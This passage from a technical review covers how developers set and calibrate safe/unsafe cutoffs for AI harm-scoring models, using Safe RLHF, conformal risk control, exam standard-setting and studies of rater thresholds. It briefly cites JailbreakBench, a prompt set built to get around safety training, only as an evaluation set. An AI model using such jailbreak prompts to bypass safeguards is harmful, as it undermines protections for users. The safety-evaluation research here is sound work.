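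| Cost model | Safe responses scored safe | Unsafe responses scored unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 44 of 466 | 534 of 534 |
| Classifier | 444 of 466 | 526 of 534 |

Safe RLHF's model was right 57.8 percent of the time, far below the 84 to 96 percent that Dai and colleagues reported. The cause of the gap is unclear. All the model's errors were safe responses that it gave positive costs. A higher cutoff might correct many of them, but Pandit and colleagues do not report results for other cutoffs. The gap could also come from a different version of the model or a different input format. The number of comparisons does not explain it for the published loss.

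Pandit and colleagues' individual examples suggest a different fault. In one, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the chatbot replies that this is impossible without a lockpick and suggests a locksmith. Safe RLHF's model gives this reply a cost of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for a refusal that calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and 0.84 for an unsafe reply about smuggling information past surveillance. The researchers conclude that the model reacts to alarming words rather than meaning. A classifier trained only on labels could have the same weakness, so they trained the main version of theirs on 2,500 examples that included harmless responses with alarming words.

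They also changed how the chatbot learns from the costs. Safe RLHF keeps adjusting the weight of the harm penalty, whereas their method uses a fixed weight and applies the penalty only when the average cost exceeds the limit. They trained a chatbot with each combination and asked people to judge the responses. JailbreakBench is a public set of prompts designed to get around safety training.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe responses, their own prompts | Safe responses, JailbreakBench |
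|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Classifier | Adjusted | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| Classifier | Fixed | 93.6% | 91.5% |

Replacing only the cost model raised the share of safe responses by 11 and 14 percentage points, which seems to contradict the *BeaverTails* experiment, where classifiers did worse. But the replacement was also trained on different data and started from a chat model with some safety training, whereas Safe RLHF's cost model started from a model without any. Neither experiment removes the comparison term while keeping the network and data the same, so neither shows how much the comparisons help or hurt.

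A developer who counts each label only once can still keep comparisons from dominating by giving the labels more weight. In the example with the fixed cost of −0.9, ten responses give 4.5 comparisons per label, so a label weight above 2.6 would keep the second response below zero. Collecting more labels has a similar effect and also averages out disagreement. The larger version of *BeaverTails* averages 3.34 annotations per response. Neither remedy corrects a wrong slope, and heavier labels may distort the gaps further.

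### Adding levels of severity

A safe/unsafe label does not distinguish a mildly harmful response from a catastrophic one. Ji and colleagues therefore graded the harm in *PKU-SafeRLHF*'s unsafe responses as minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm needs no outside help, moderate harm needs intervention by professionals or the government, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs national or international resources. Human annotators chose the final labels after GPT-4 suggested them.

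These levels could supply further cutpoints on the cost scale:

P(A labelled moderate or severe) = σ(β·(C(A) − t₂))

Here t₂ is the cutpoint between minor and moderate harm. A developer could then attach a warning to minor harm and block anything worse. The extra labels would also show how far an unsafe response lies above zero. However, the cost model in *PKU-SafeRLHF* uses only safe/unsafe labels. The researchers used the severity levels to train a separate moderation model, which distinguished safe from unsafe responses with 93 percent accuracy. It correctly identified 85 percent of moderate cases and 64 percent of severe ones, but only 47 percent of minor ones. Most of the responses it graded wrongly still counted as unsafe, so a filter with a single cutoff would have caught them.

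A cost model could use the levels only if they followed the same order as the comparisons. They may not, because the levels depend heavily on how many people a response could harm. Helping to kill one person can count as moderate, while leaking millions of health records counts as severe. Raters who compared the two might well judge the killing to be worse.

Fang and colleagues' 2026 network still combines comparisons with yes/no labels and assumes the same noise in both. WildReward, also from 2026, drops comparisons, which avoids the problem of unequal slopes but loses any extra consistency that comparisons provide.

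## How many absolute labels a ranking needs, and how to calibrate the cutoff

Safe RLHF uses safe/unsafe labels to train the cost model. A developer who already has a preference model trained only on comparisons can keep it unchanged and use labels just to set a cutoff on its scores. In the ideal case, this takes very few labels.

### Searching a ranking for the line

Suppose a developer has 1,024 responses correctly ranked from least to most harmful, and knows that the last one is unsafe. A rater labels a response in the middle. If it is unsafe, so is every response after it, and if it is safe, so is every response before it. The rater then repeats this on the responses still in doubt. Each label halves the number of possible cutoffs, so ten labels are enough. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, describe a version that labels both ends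 of the ranking first and needs at most 12 labels here.

Raters make mistakes. If each label is wrong 20 percent of the time, all ten are right only 11 percent of the time. The developer can instead ask 15 raters at each of the ten steps, for a total of 150 labels, and follow the majority. If the raters' errors are independent, a majority of 15 is wrong 0.4 percent of the time, so the search fails at most about 4 percent of the time.

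That calculation is optimistic because labels are noisiest near the threshold t, where the search ends up. If the probability of an "unsafe" label is σ(s − t), the error rate is 20 percent only for responses 1.39 away from t.

| Distance from threshold | Single labels that are right | Labels needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 43 |
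| 0.1 | 52% | about 1,080 |

If the 1,024 responses are evenly spread between −4 and 4, with the threshold at 0, neighbours are 0.008 apart, so the outcomes of the last few steps are close to random. This does limited damage, because the misplaced responses divide raters almost evenly. Discarding each majority after one step still wastes information. If the developer knows the curve's slope, fitting a single curve to 150 labels near the threshold would locate the threshold with a standard error of 0.16, or about 21 places in the ranking.

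### What ranking errors cost

Comparisons can also save labels when no ranking exists yet. Suppose each response has two measured features, such as how dangerous its topic is and how much detail it gives, and a straight line separates safe responses from unsafe ones. With labels alone, a developer may have to label almost every response. Kane and colleagues show that if the developer can also ask for comparisons, the total number of labels and comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of responses.

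Their algorithm has a rater label 30 responses and uses comparisons to find the least harmful of the unsafe ones. Moving from that response towards the other unsafe ones leads away from the boundary between safe and unsafe, so the algorithm can mark a wedge of responses as unsafe without asking about them. It does the same on the safe side, then repeats the process with the remaining responses. With three or more features, the worst case again needs about as many questions as there are responses, unless the features have limited precision or the responses keep some distance from the boundary. The proofs also assume that raters never make mistakes.

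*Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) allows for mistakes in both labels and comparisons. Its algorithm sorts the responses by comparisons, cuts the sorted list into groups and runs a binary search over the groups, taking a majority vote among several labels from each group it visits. It needs about as many labels as it takes to find a cutoff on a line, however many features the classifier uses. The paper proves that no algorithm can do much better, because comparisons alone cannot locate the cutoff. Comparisons may not save many labels when answers are noisy. In one result from *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020), adding comparisons improves on the best bound for labels alone only over a narrow range of noise levels.

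Labels cannot fix a bad ranking if the developer uses them only to place a cutoff. Suppose 500 safe and 500 unsafe responses are ranked from least to most harmful, and the ranking is perfect except that it puts 100 of the unsafe responses just below 100 of the safe ones. Only 10,000 of the 499,500 pairs, or 2 percent, are in the wrong order. But a cutoff below both groups of 100 stops 100 safe responses, a cutoff above both lets 100 unsafe ones through, and a cutoff between them makes both errors. Any cutoff therefore misclassifies at least 10 percent of the responses.

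Xu and colleagues prove that the worst-case error rate is the square root of the share of misordered pairs, counting only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Here, that worst-case rate is 14 percent. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5 percent, the ranking could misorder no more than 0.25 percent of these pairs. Safe RLHF's cost models misordered about a quarter of their test pairs, though many of those test pairs may have contained two safe or two unsafe responses.

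Narasimhan and Agarwal (2013), in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability*, start from a fixed ranking and a random sample of labelled examples. The method sorts the sample by score, tries a cutoff in every gap between neighbouring scores, and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors. They prove a bound on how much worse the result is than the best possible classifier:

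excess error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p)·r ) + √( 32·(2(ln 2n + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n )

Here p is the share of responses that are unsafe, and n is the number of labels. The ranking's regret, r, is how much more often it misorders an unsafe and a safe response than the best possible ranking would. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. In the example with 1,000 responses, p is 0.5 and r is 0.04, so the first term is again 14 percent, and adding labels does not reduce it. The second term shrinks as n grows, but with 1,000 labels and 95 percent confidence it is still 0.83, which makes the bound nearly uninformative.

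Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained ranking models on a third of each of two datasets, one of spam and one of internet advertisements, then discarded that third. They used varying amounts of another third either to place a cutoff on the old ranking or to train a new classifier, and tested both on the rest. Placing a cutoff worked better when there was little new data. With plenty of it, the new classifier did as well or better, because errors in the old ranking limited what any cutoff could achieve. A developer with a decent preference model and a few hundred labels would probably do better to place a cutoff, provided the scores are comparable between prompts.

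### Deriving the cutoff from the costs of error

A cutoff that makes the fewest errors is not necessarily the best one, because releasing a poison recipe may be much worse than blocking a recipe for soup. Suppose a response has probability q of being unsafe, releasing an unsafe response costs M, and blocking a safe one costs B. The expected cost of releasing the response is q·M and the expected cost of blocking it is (1 − q)·B. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

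q > B / (B + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cutoff is a 50 percent probability of an "unsafe" label. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1 percent. On a log-odds scale such as Safe RLHF's, the 10 percent cutoff lies at log(1/9), or −2.2. A cutoff at zero corresponds to 50 percent, so it makes sense only if both errors are equally bad. How much worse a miss is may also differ by topic, in which case each topic needs its own cutoff.

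We can use the same reasoning to decide when to send a response to a human reviewer. Suppose B is 1, M is 9, and a review adds a loss of 0.5 but always reaches the right answer. Releasing the response has the lowest expected loss when q is below 5.6 percent, blocking it does when q is above 50 percent, and review does in between.

This rule needs probabilities that are *calibrated*, so that among responses given a 20 percent probability of being unsafe, about 20 percent are unsafe. Calibration is separate from ranking well. Squaring every probability keeps the order the same but makes a calibrated model understate the risk. A model that gives every response a probability of 20 percent is calibrated if a fifth of them are unsafe, but it cannot rank them. Even a calibrated model that ranks well will make serious mistakes if its cutoff ignores how bad each kind of error is.

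### Turning scores into probabilities

*Logistic calibration*, also called Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to labels that the developer did not use for training:

P(unsafe) = σ( a·s + b )

The slope a corrects the unit of the score and b corrects its origin. If the best fit is a = 0.8 and b = −1.2, a response with a score of 1.5 has a 50 percent chance of being unsafe. To block responses with at least a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, the developer solves 0.8·s − 1.2 = −2.2, where −2.2 is the log-odds of 10 percent, and sets the cutoff at −1.25. The method can work with fairly few labels because it estimates only two numbers. But it assumes that the log-odds of an "unsafe" label rise in a straight line with the score, and collecting more labels will not remove the error if they don't.

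*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the probability that a response is unsafe never falls as the score rises. The developer sorts the labelled responses from lowest to highest score and writes 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until no value is higher than the next.

| Response, in order of score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
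|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

Narasimhan and Agarwal prove that this procedure gives calibrated probabilities when given the full distribution of responses, and that with a sample the error shrinks as the sample grows. With a small sample it can be badly overconfident at the lowest and highest scores. For example, if the only two labelled responses with low scores are both safe, the fitted probability that such a response is unsafe is 0, even though two labels are poor evidence for that. A logistic curve is usually safer with a hundred labels, and isotonic regression becomes more attractive with thousands.

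Neither method can recover missing prompt offsets. In the earlier example, the three wine-stain answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and so do the three sedative answers. If raters call every sedative answer unsafe and every stain answer safe, and both prompts are equally common, half the responses at each score are unsafe. Both methods then give all six answers a 50 percent probability of being unsafe. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated but useless for a filter. The developer would have to let the curve depend on the prompt as well as the score, or retrain the model with labels.

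The developer learns most about where to put the cutoff by labelling responses near its expected position, but those labels give a biased estimate of how many unsafe responses the filter will miss overall. To estimate that, the developer needs a random sample, or weights that correct for how the responses were selected. The estimate applies only to prompts like those in the sample.

### Limiting the rate of misses directly

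A developer may care less about probabilities than about a promise such as "the filter misses at most 10 percent of unsafe responses". Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a way to choose a cutoff that keeps an average loss below a chosen limit α. The developer takes n labelled examples and computes the average loss R(c) at every possible cutoff c. The method then picks the least strict cutoff for which

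(n / (n + 1))·R(c) + L / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here L is the largest loss that one example can cause. To limit misses, the developer uses only unsafe responses as examples and counts each one that gets through as a loss of 1. With 99 unsafe responses and a limit of 10 percent, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/100 ≤ 0.10, so the cutoff may miss at most nine. With a limit of 1 percent, it may miss none. With fewer than 99 examples, no cutoff satisfies a limit of 1 percent, so the filter has to block everything.

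With the extra term, we assume the next response will cause the largest possible loss. A cutoff chosen using that response's true loss would keep the average loss over all n + 1 responses within the limit. Using the largest possible loss instead gives a cutoff that is at least as strict.

The scores don't have to be calibrated or even rank well, but a poor ranking causes overblocking, as it would with the stain and sedative scores.

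The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The labelled examples and the new response must be *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, and the loss must never increase as the cutoff becomes stricter. The second assumption holds if the loss counts only misses, but not if it also includes false alarms, because a stricter cutoff causes more of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when this assumption fails, the procedure can exceed its limit by almost any amount.

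The guarantee also holds only on average across calibration samples. In a test on images of gut polyps, the researchers set the limit on missed pixels at 10 percent and calibrated on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share of missed pixels averaged 9.87 percent with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits exceeded 10 percent. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence that a particular cutoff misses less than 1 percent of unsafe responses needs more evidence, such as catching 299 in a row.

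Later methods relax some of these limits. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls the average of the worst losses, which suits rare disasters better than an ordinary average does, but it keeps both assumptions. When the loss has no cutoff to tune, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adjusts how a system chooses its actions instead. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows that the original procedure leaves part of the permitted error unused, and recovers some of it.

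### The Llama 2 cutoff and later practice

*Llama 2* (2023) gives an unusually detailed example. Meta's safety model scored each response between 0 and 1, with higher scores for safer responses, and Meta treated scores below 0.15 as unsafe. This is equivalent to a cutoff of 0.85 on a scale where higher scores mean more harm. On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe (the *precision*), but these were only 55 percent of all unsafe responses (the *recall*).

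Meta used this cutoff during training, not to filter what users saw. The chatbot's reward came from the safety model if the prompt was tagged for risky content or the response was beyond the cutoff, and from a separate helpfulness model otherwise. An unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could therefore be rewarded for helpfulness if the safety model did not score it beyond the cutoff. If the harm score were a calibrated probability, a cutoff of 0.85 would be right only if a false alarm were 5.7 times as bad as a miss. Tagging may justify some of that leniency, but the paper does not derive the cutoff from how bad each error is.

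Meta also trained the safety model with and without an extra loss term based on safe/unsafe labels. The term raised accuracy on comparisons only from 63.7 to 64.5 percent, but it raised recall at a cutoff of 0.5 from 73.0 to 90.4 percent. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can get much better at placing responses relative to a cutoff while hardly improving at ranking them. The paper doesn't report precision at that cutoff, so part of the gain may come from the model scoring all responses as more harmful.

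The paper also calls its models well calibrated, but in a weaker sense than the one used here. Three people rated each response on a seven-point scale, and the average model score rose with their ratings. Scores could rise with the ratings and still be far from the actual share of unsafe responses.

Few developers seem to publish a numerical cutoff together with its error rates. Some newer systems define the cutoff in words instead. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes language models that read a text with one or more written policies and classify it under each policy. A developer can then move the cutoff by rewriting the policy, without collecting new comparisons, but human judgement is still needed to check the result. OpenAI tested the models against a reference set of labels and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the labels for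 every policy supplied. This directly tests agreement with the cutoff each policy sets, but a single accuracy figure does not separate misses from false alarms.

### How examiners place a line on an ordered scale

Exam boards have faced the same problem for much longer. Marks put candidates in order, but someone has to decide which mark is enough to pass. In the *Angoff method*, each member of a panel imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. If a member's estimates for three questions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, that member's pass mark is their sum, 2 out of 3. The board averages the members' pass marks to set the final one.

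In the *bookmark method*, panel members receive test questions in order of difficulty and place a bookmark where the borderline candidate's chance of success falls below a set level, often two-thirds. A safety team could adapt this by listing responses in order of harm and asking each policy expert to mark the first one the policy forbids. This uses the ranking efficiently, but an error in the ranking near the bookmark would mislead the whole panel.

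Different panels may set different cutoffs. *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results* (Clauser, Margolis and Clauser, 2014) studied six Angoff exercises, each with three panels. In four of them, differences between panels made up a large part of the total error. Agreement within one panel can therefore make a cutoff look more stable than it is, so a developer should convene at least two panels before relying on it.

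A panel that sets a cutoff may not be estimating anything. The training text *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* quotes Richard Jaeger's 1989 view that a right answer may exist only in the judges' minds. It also gives Gregory Cizek's 1993 definition of standard setting as properly following a prescribed system of rules, which he compares to due process in law. Cizek's definition suits a policy line better than a rater's threshold. A company can defend its policy line by showing who set it and how, but a claim about where raters draw the line can be false even if the rules were followed.

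Exam boards have also used comparisons to set grade boundaries. Examiners see one script from this year and one from last year, with the marks removed, and say which is better. The suggested boundary is the mark at which examiners are as likely to prefer this year's script as one at last year's boundary. *A summary of OCR's pilots of the use of Comparative Judgement* (Benton, Gill and colleagues, 2022) reports 13 such trials by the English exam board OCR. The suggested boundaries ranged from 8 percent of the available marks below the actual ones to 8 percent above, and averaged 1 percent below. The margin of error for a single boundary was about 5 percent of the marks.

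The newer designs, in which most scripts appear only once, took about 30 hours of examiners' time. They were roughly as precise as the exam regulator Ofqual's earlier trials, *Improving awarding*, which used over 1,000 comparisons on average. But the actual boundaries came largely from statistics about past results, so a small gap between them and the boundaries from the comparisons makes the comparisons plausible but doesn't show that they are correct.

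These examiners compare answers to different questions, which most preference datasets leave out. A developer could do the same by having raters compare a new chatbot's responses with an old one's responses to different prompts, then carrying the old cutoff over to the new scores. The comparisons do not create a boundary, so somebody must have set last year's by other means.

Carrying a boundary over can also be imprecise. Benton (2025), in *Is one comparative judgement exercise for one exam paper sufficient*, found that most boundaries across seven exam papers in three subjects had a margin of error of 3 marks or less. For the lowest grade on one English literature paper, however, the margin was 12 marks out of 60, because few candidates had scored that low. In psychology, the comparisons for one paper lowered the boundary for an A from 62 to 54, while those for another raised it from 69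 to 76. A safety team that applied one topic's cutoff to all the others could therefore set it too high for some topics and too low for others.

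## How thresholds differ between raters and shift within one rater

Two safety raters can draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places for the same responses, just as two exam panels can set different pass marks for the same paper. One rater's line can also move over time. The cutoff that a developer fits to safe/unsafe labels therefore depends on who gave the labels and when.

### Different thresholds or different orders

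A nurse and a librarian judge four responses: an insult aimed at a politician, a crash diet, a sexually explicit story and a guide to picking locks. The table shows two ways they could disagree.

| Disagreement | Nurse's order, mildest first | Librarian's order, mildest first | Nurse calls unsafe | Librarian calls unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds only | insult, diet, story, locks | insult, diet, story, locks | diet, story, locks | locks |
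| Order only | insult, diet, story, locks | diet, insult, locks, story | story, locks | story, locks |

Comparisons don't reveal differences between raters' thresholds. In the top row, the two raters make the same choice in all six possible comparisons, but they give the same label to only two of the four responses. Labels can also fail to show that raters order the responses differently. In the bottom row, all four labels match, but the raters choose opposite ways when they compare the insult with the diet or the story with the lock guide.

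Since raters' choices are noisy, opposite choices show a difference in order only if each person gives the same answer when asked again.

A developer can correct for differences between raters' thresholds only if the raters rank items by harm in the same order. The developer can then place every rater on one harm scale and estimate how far apart their thresholds are. If raters order the items differently, there is no single scale on which each of them has a threshold.

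### The many-facet Rasch model

The *many-facet Rasch model* takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and assumes a shared order. It applies when raters answer several graded questions about each text:

log( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = θ(n) − δ(i) − α(j) − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability that rater j gives text n the rating k on question i. The text's harm is θ(n), and δ(i) measures how harmful a text must be to score highly on that question. The last term, τ(k), is the difficulty of getting rating k instead of the one below it. Each rater has one number, α(j), which shifts all of that rater's cutpoints up or down together. The higher α(j) is, the more harmful a text must be before the rater gives it a higher rating.

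For a yes/no question where θ − δ − τ is 0.5, a rater with α = 0 says yes 62 percent of the time and a rater with α = 1 says yes 38 percent of the time. If we subtract one rater's log-odds from the other's, the terms for the text, the question and the rating step cancel, leaving only the difference between the two values of α. The model therefore predicts the same log-odds gap between two raters for every text and question, and researchers can test this.

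Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used the model to build the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. It contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, which 11,143 American workers on Mechanical Turk rated on ten questions. The questions run from whether a comment is respectful to whether it supports genocide.

The raters had to share some texts, as they must for any model with rater-specific cutpoints. Each worker rated 26 comments, six of them from a common reference set. The researchers sorted the other comments into groups of four and assigned each group at random to four batches, which linked workers through overlapping comments. The estimated shifts had a reliability of 94 percent, so estimation error accounts for only a small part of the differences between workers.

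Kennedy and colleagues conclude that raters do not need to agree. Two people with very different thresholds should give different ratings to the same comment, and a project that drops whoever disagrees with the majority may lose its most consistent strict and lenient raters. The researchers instead looked for consistency within each rater and removed people whose answers suggested poor-quality work, partly by checking how well those answers fitted the model. But someone who carefully and consistently orders hate speech differently from everyone else would also fit badly, so the procedure could discard evidence against the shared order it assumes.

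They then trained a neural network to predict each rating from the comment and the rater's α. Such a network can estimate how a rater with any chosen threshold would answer, which is more useful for setting a cutoff than predicting the average answer.

### Do raters share an order?

The four raters in *DisaBench* ranked harm categories almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, while their median ratings ran from 2 to 4. This is limited evidence that they shared an order but had different thresholds, because the rankings use average ratings of 10 to 32 prompts per category, and averaging hides disagreement about individual cases. The raters agreed less on single prompts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63. When two of them labelled a chatbot's responses as harmful or safe, they disagreed on 27.2 percent of 525 responses.

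Agreement also varied by topic. It was barely above chance for responses that pitied disabled people (a kappa of 0.09), low for those that ignored a disability where it mattered (0.18), and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. Different thresholds could produce this pattern if the pitying responses all fall near the raters' thresholds. But the paper also reports that each rater gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability. This suggests that their rankings also differed somewhat, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.99.

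Better evidence comes from *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), a study of veterinary advice. The researchers asked 18 veterinary practitioners, students and recent graduates how much harm could result if a claim in an AI-written answer was wrong and a vet acted on it. The scale ran from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient), and three people rated each of 4,986 claims. Agreement was modest, with an alpha of 0.46. The researchers then fitted a model with separate cutpoints for each rater. The raters were mostly close in what the paper calls "harm sensitivity", but their cutpoints differed substantially. Their answers were about as noisy as the model predicts, which suggests that they used the scale differently rather than answered carelessly.

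In the model, everyone's ratings rise equally steeply with harm, so "sensitivity" here seems to mean where a rater's cutpoints are centred. Suppose one vet has cutpoints at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and another has them at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Both sets are centred on zero, but the first vet's rating rises from 3 to 4 at a harm of 1 and the second's at 0.2. A model with one shift per rater would give both vets the same cutpoints, but a developer who blocked everything rated 4 or higher would get a different cutoff from each.

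Language models used as raters show a similar mixture. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave the ten hate-speech questions to nine models and placed the models on the human scale. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median human. When the researchers built a second scale from the models' ratings alone, its order of comments correlated at 0.916 with the human scale's. Despite this high correlation, if the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two scales put about one pair of comments in eight in opposite orders, in some cases because of noise.

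Sachdeva and Boudol found that one shift per model was not enough to describe the differences. They estimated a separate adjustment for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 differed significantly from zero. The models applied the general label "hate speech" even more readily than their overall thresholds implied, but they were generally less likely than expected to label a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. A developer who made only one correction per model would still get too many "hate speech" labels and too few labels for violence.

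The thresholds also depended on whom a comment attacked, with 82 of 126 adjustments statistically significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected. With nearly 54,000 model-comment combinations, even small differences can be significant, so these counts show that the simple model is wrong but not by how much. Across 33 models, more capable ones tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52), so newer models may be closer to human raters.

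### The case against a common scale

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, allow each rater to have a separate perception of how severe a violation is, and assume no common scale that links these perceptions. They object to a common scale partly on empirical grounds, since earlier research found that people's use of scores often violates simple models in which each rater adds a constant or stretches the scale. They are also concerned about whose views count, because a common-scale model projects everyone's perceptions onto one line, "reducing pluralistic variations to misfit or residual error". If a minority sees a kind of harm that others miss, the model treats the minority's judgements as noise.

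They use a yes/no reference in place of a scale and check whether a rater's scores track it. The reference can be the labels of trained raters who follow a guideline, or the judgements of the rest of the crowd. For a responsive rater, responses with higher scores should be more likely to be unsafe according to the reference, and unsafe responses should get higher scores than safe ones.

The *monotonic precision area* measures the first condition. For each score, we find the share of responses with that score that are unsafe according to the reference. We then take each lower score in turn, subtract the highest share found at or below it from the current score's share, and add up the differences for all scores. We divide this total by its largest possible value, which is 6 on a scale from 0 to 4, and replace negative results with 0, so the measure ranges from 0 to 1. The examples below are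 invented.

| Share unsafe at scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Monotonic precision area |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.67 |

The second row describes a rater for whom a 3 means no more than a 1.

Mishra and colleagues applied the measure to ratings of AI-generated images by 30 demographic groups, defined by ethnicity, age and gender. Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest values when compared with the labels of guideline-trained raters. Among East Asian raters as a whole, the share of images that the trained raters called unsafe did not consistently rise as scores went from 1 to 3. These groups still separated safe from unsafe images about as well as others. When groups were compared with the rest of the crowd instead, Black groups did worst on both conditions. The researchers suggest that the crowd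 as a whole misses harms that marginalised people notice, and that the guideline may have covered those harms.

A second dataset, with 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, gave similar results. Groups for whom religion was important and LGBTQ+ groups had lower values, and groups aged 18 to 24 matched the crowd most closely. In this dataset, standard measures of ranking accuracy were almost unrelated to the new measure, with correlations below 0.1.

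These results are evidence against assuming a single shift per rater, but they do not establish that the groups order harm differently. The raters in the bottom two rows of the table both order the responses perfectly and differ only in their cutpoints. The second rater gives scores of up to 3 to responses that the reference calls safe, which lowers the measure from 1.00 to 0.67. A low value can therefore come from thresholds alone. When the crowd is the reference, the analyses average over four different boundaries, which should reduce this problem. Careless answers would also lower the measure.

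The theory is also partly compatible with a common order. Mishra and colleagues assume that true severity is the main influence on every rater's judgement and always shifts it in the same direction. If severity were the only influence, all raters would share one order and differ only in spacing and thresholds.

Comments from raters give some support to both sides. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,372 comments from 637 people who judged 1,000 AI-generated images. Raters seemed to apply an unwritten hierarchy in which nudity could outweigh stereotypes or violence. This hierarchy may vary between raters, or most of them may share one that differs from the developer's policy.

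The same study found group differences that did not depend on the topic. On a scale from 0 to 4, men's average rating rose from 0.77 to 1.13 when the question changed from how harmful they found an image to how harmful others would find it. Women's rose less, from 0.98 to 1.21. The gap between these increases barely changed after the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images, so the gap was not just a reaction to pictures of women.

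### Testing for a shared order, and averaging thresholds

A direct test would have the same people compare responses on different topics, such as an explicit story and a lock-picking guide, and repeat the comparisons some weeks later. If the nurse reliably picks one and the librarian reliably picks the other, no difference in thresholds can explain their disagreement. If most such conflicts disappear on repetition, a common order is a good approximation.

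Labels allow a second test, in which a developer fits one model with a single shift per rater and another with a shift for each rater on each topic, then compares how well they predict held-out labels. Unlike a count of significant results, this measures how much the exceptions matter. The evidence so far suggests that raters mostly share a common order, with exceptions for particular topics and groups, so a separate shift for each topic is probably the safer starting point where there are enough labels.

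If raters share an order, averaging their thresholds is mathematically valid, because changing the scale's origin or unit changes the average in the same way. The choice to average still needs a reason. If three raters have thresholds of 1, 2 and 6, the mean is 3, and a cutoff there releases a response at 2.5 that two of the three call unsafe. A cutoff at the median, 2, follows the majority. A company that wants to protect its most cautious users could use the lowest threshold instead. The mean also depends on who is in the pool, so hiring more people like the first rater would lower it.

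If raters rank responses in different orders, averaging their rankings can produce a result that satisfies none of them. Suppose the nurse calls only the lock guide unsafe and the librarian calls only the explicit story unsafe. Averaging their rankings puts the two responses at the same point, so every cutoff blocks both or neither, but each rater wanted to block only one.

Whether to average raters' thresholds depends on what the labels are for. Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish *descriptive* annotation, which invites raters to give their own views, from *prescriptive* annotation, which asks them to apply a guideline. In a descriptive project, differences between thresholds are findings about people, and a developer may summarise them or keep them separate. In a prescriptive project, they are errors, and the right response is to clarify the guideline or retrain the raters, because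 the average of several misreadings need not match the threshold the guideline sets.

Real projects can mix the two. In *DisaBench*, people with disabilities labelled responses partly from experience. A fifth rater, who had expertise in testing AI systems but no experience of disability, settled the 143 disputes, calling 57 responses harmful and 86 safe. Guidelines also do not remove personal standards. Wang and colleagues found no moral language in their instructions, yet an automated classifier detected moral sentiment in 24.4 percent of the comments. Some raters also treated a badly drawn face as a sign of harm.

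### One rater on different occasions

A person may give different harm ratings to the same content. Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar prompts that 100 people had rated for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. In three pairs, both prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and one person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it. In the other four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful, but in 7.9 percent of cases the rater scored the other prompt more than 15 points higher.

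Those reversals could occur even if each person's order of harm is stable. People rated each prompt separately, so their threshold could have moved between the two ratings. Random noise could also have caused the reversals. To tell drift from noise, a researcher needs dated, repeated ratings of the same items, because drift moves most ratings in the same direction while noise scatters them in both.

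A second dataset contained exact repeats of prompt-response pairs. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But Ghafouri and colleagues analysed only the 44 repeats whose ratings differed by at least 15 points, so these cases don't show how common such inconsistency is.

They also found that less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65). Unreliable raters may really be more lenient, but part of the pattern could also come from the ends of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

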